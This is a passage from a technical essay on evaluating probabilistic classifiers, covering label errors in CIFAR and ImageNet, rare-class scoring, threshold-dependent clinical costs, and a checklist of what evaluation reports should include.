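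|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

Nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Suppose a classifier recognizes the 318 mislabelled CIFAR-100 images correctly and gives each wrong label a probability of 0.0001. Those images alone add 0.29 to its NLL. They add only 0.15 for a more cautious classifier that gives each wrong label a probability of 0.01. On CIFAR-100, averaging 100 samples of cyclical SGLD lowered a ResNet-110's calibrated NLL by 0.22, so caution on mislabelled images could in principle account for much of an improvement that size. The same images would make the two classifiers' Brier scores differ by only about 0.001, so it is worth checking whether both scores improve.

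Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, presumably because the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes. On ImageNet with corrected labels, a ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by 6 percentage points. These results are for accuracy, but a network that has learned to predict annotators' mistakes will also have a better NLL on test labels that contain those mistakes.

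### Rare classes

An average over images weights each class by its frequency. Suppose 50 of 10,000 scans show a rare disease, and a classifier gives every scan a probability of 0.005 for it. This classifier can't recognize the disease, yet its NLL is 0.031 and its Brier score is 0.010, both far better than a good network's scores on CIFAR-10.

Improvements on the rare class also barely change the overall score. Lowering the average NLL on the 50 diseased scans by 1, for instance by raising the typical probability assigned to disease from 0.1 to 0.27, lowers the overall NLL by 0.005, which is less than the variation between training runs. CIFAR-10 scores don't have this problem because the test set has 1,000 images of each class, but scores on a hospital's scans usually would. Scoring each class separately solves the problem, although the score for a rare class then has a large standard error.

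### Scores and decisions

Someone who acts on a prediction needs low costs, and the classifier with the better score doesn't always provide them. Consider 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease, and two invented classifiers:

- Classifier A gives 600 scans a probability of 0.01 (6 of them show the disease) and 400 scans a probability of 0.235 (94 do).
- Classifier B gives 940 scans a probability of 0.05 (47 show the disease) and 60 scans a probability of 0.883 (53 do).

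Both classifiers are calibrated, so recalibration can't improve either. B has the better NLL (0.208 against 0.252) and the better Brier score (0.102 against 0.156).

A clinic refers a patient to a specialist when the probability of disease is above a threshold. If a missed case does $r$ times as much harm as a needless referral, the best threshold is $1/(1+r)$. The table gives the total harm for all 1,000 scans, counting each needless referral as 1.

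| Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.04 | 450 | 900 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 360 | 430 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 330 | 195 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 54 |

At a threshold of 0.10, A refers 400 patients and misses 6 cases, while B refers only 60 and misses 47. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless referral, A is the better choice despite its worse scores. A's errors do less total harm at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.12, and B's do less from 0.12 to 0.88. B does better on a score that averages over all thresholds because its range is much wider.

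Assel and other medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for including thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues discuss this objection and respond by keeping the averaging but restricting it to plausible thresholds. With the costs from the machine inspector example ($1-c$ for a missed case and $c$ for a needless referral), the average cost per 1,000 scans over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 38.9 for A and 25.4 for B. Over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20, the two are nearly equal, at 43.5 and 42.0. From 0.02 to 0.10, A's average cost is much lower, at 24.0 against 39.3 for B.

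If everyone agrees on a single threshold, there is no need to average over thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) proves that the Brier loss at one fixed threshold always selects the same model as net benefit, a popular medical measure that counts correct referrals and subtracts a weighted count of needless ones. With many classes there is usually no single threshold, because confusing a cat with a dog may be less serious than confusing it with a truck. The best approach is then to assign a penalty to each kind of confusion and add up the penalties on test images.

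### What a report should contain

A reader can check most of these inferences if the report includes the following:

- The exact formula for each score, because authors use "NLL" both for the score of the average and for the mean score of the samples, and several versions of the Brier score are in use.
- Scores before and after temperature scaling for every method, because one fitted number can remove much of an apparent advantage.
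- Accuracy and a measure of calibration next to each score, because a better total can hide worse calibration.
- The paired standard error of each difference, because separate error bars ignore the difficulty that the classifiers share.
- The number of complete training or sampling runs and the spread between them, because one lucky run can produce a difference of 0.01 in NLL.
- The probability floor and the images with the largest differences, because a handful of them can decide an NLL comparison.
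- The source of the test labels and any known errors, because they determine how low a score can go.
- Scores for each class when the classes differ in size, because an average can hide complete failure on a rare one.
- Agreement with a long HMC run on a network small enough to allow it, if the authors claim a better posterior approximation, because a test score doesn't measure that.
- Costs at the thresholds that users would apply, if the authors recommend the classifier for a particular decision, because the ranking can change with the threshold.
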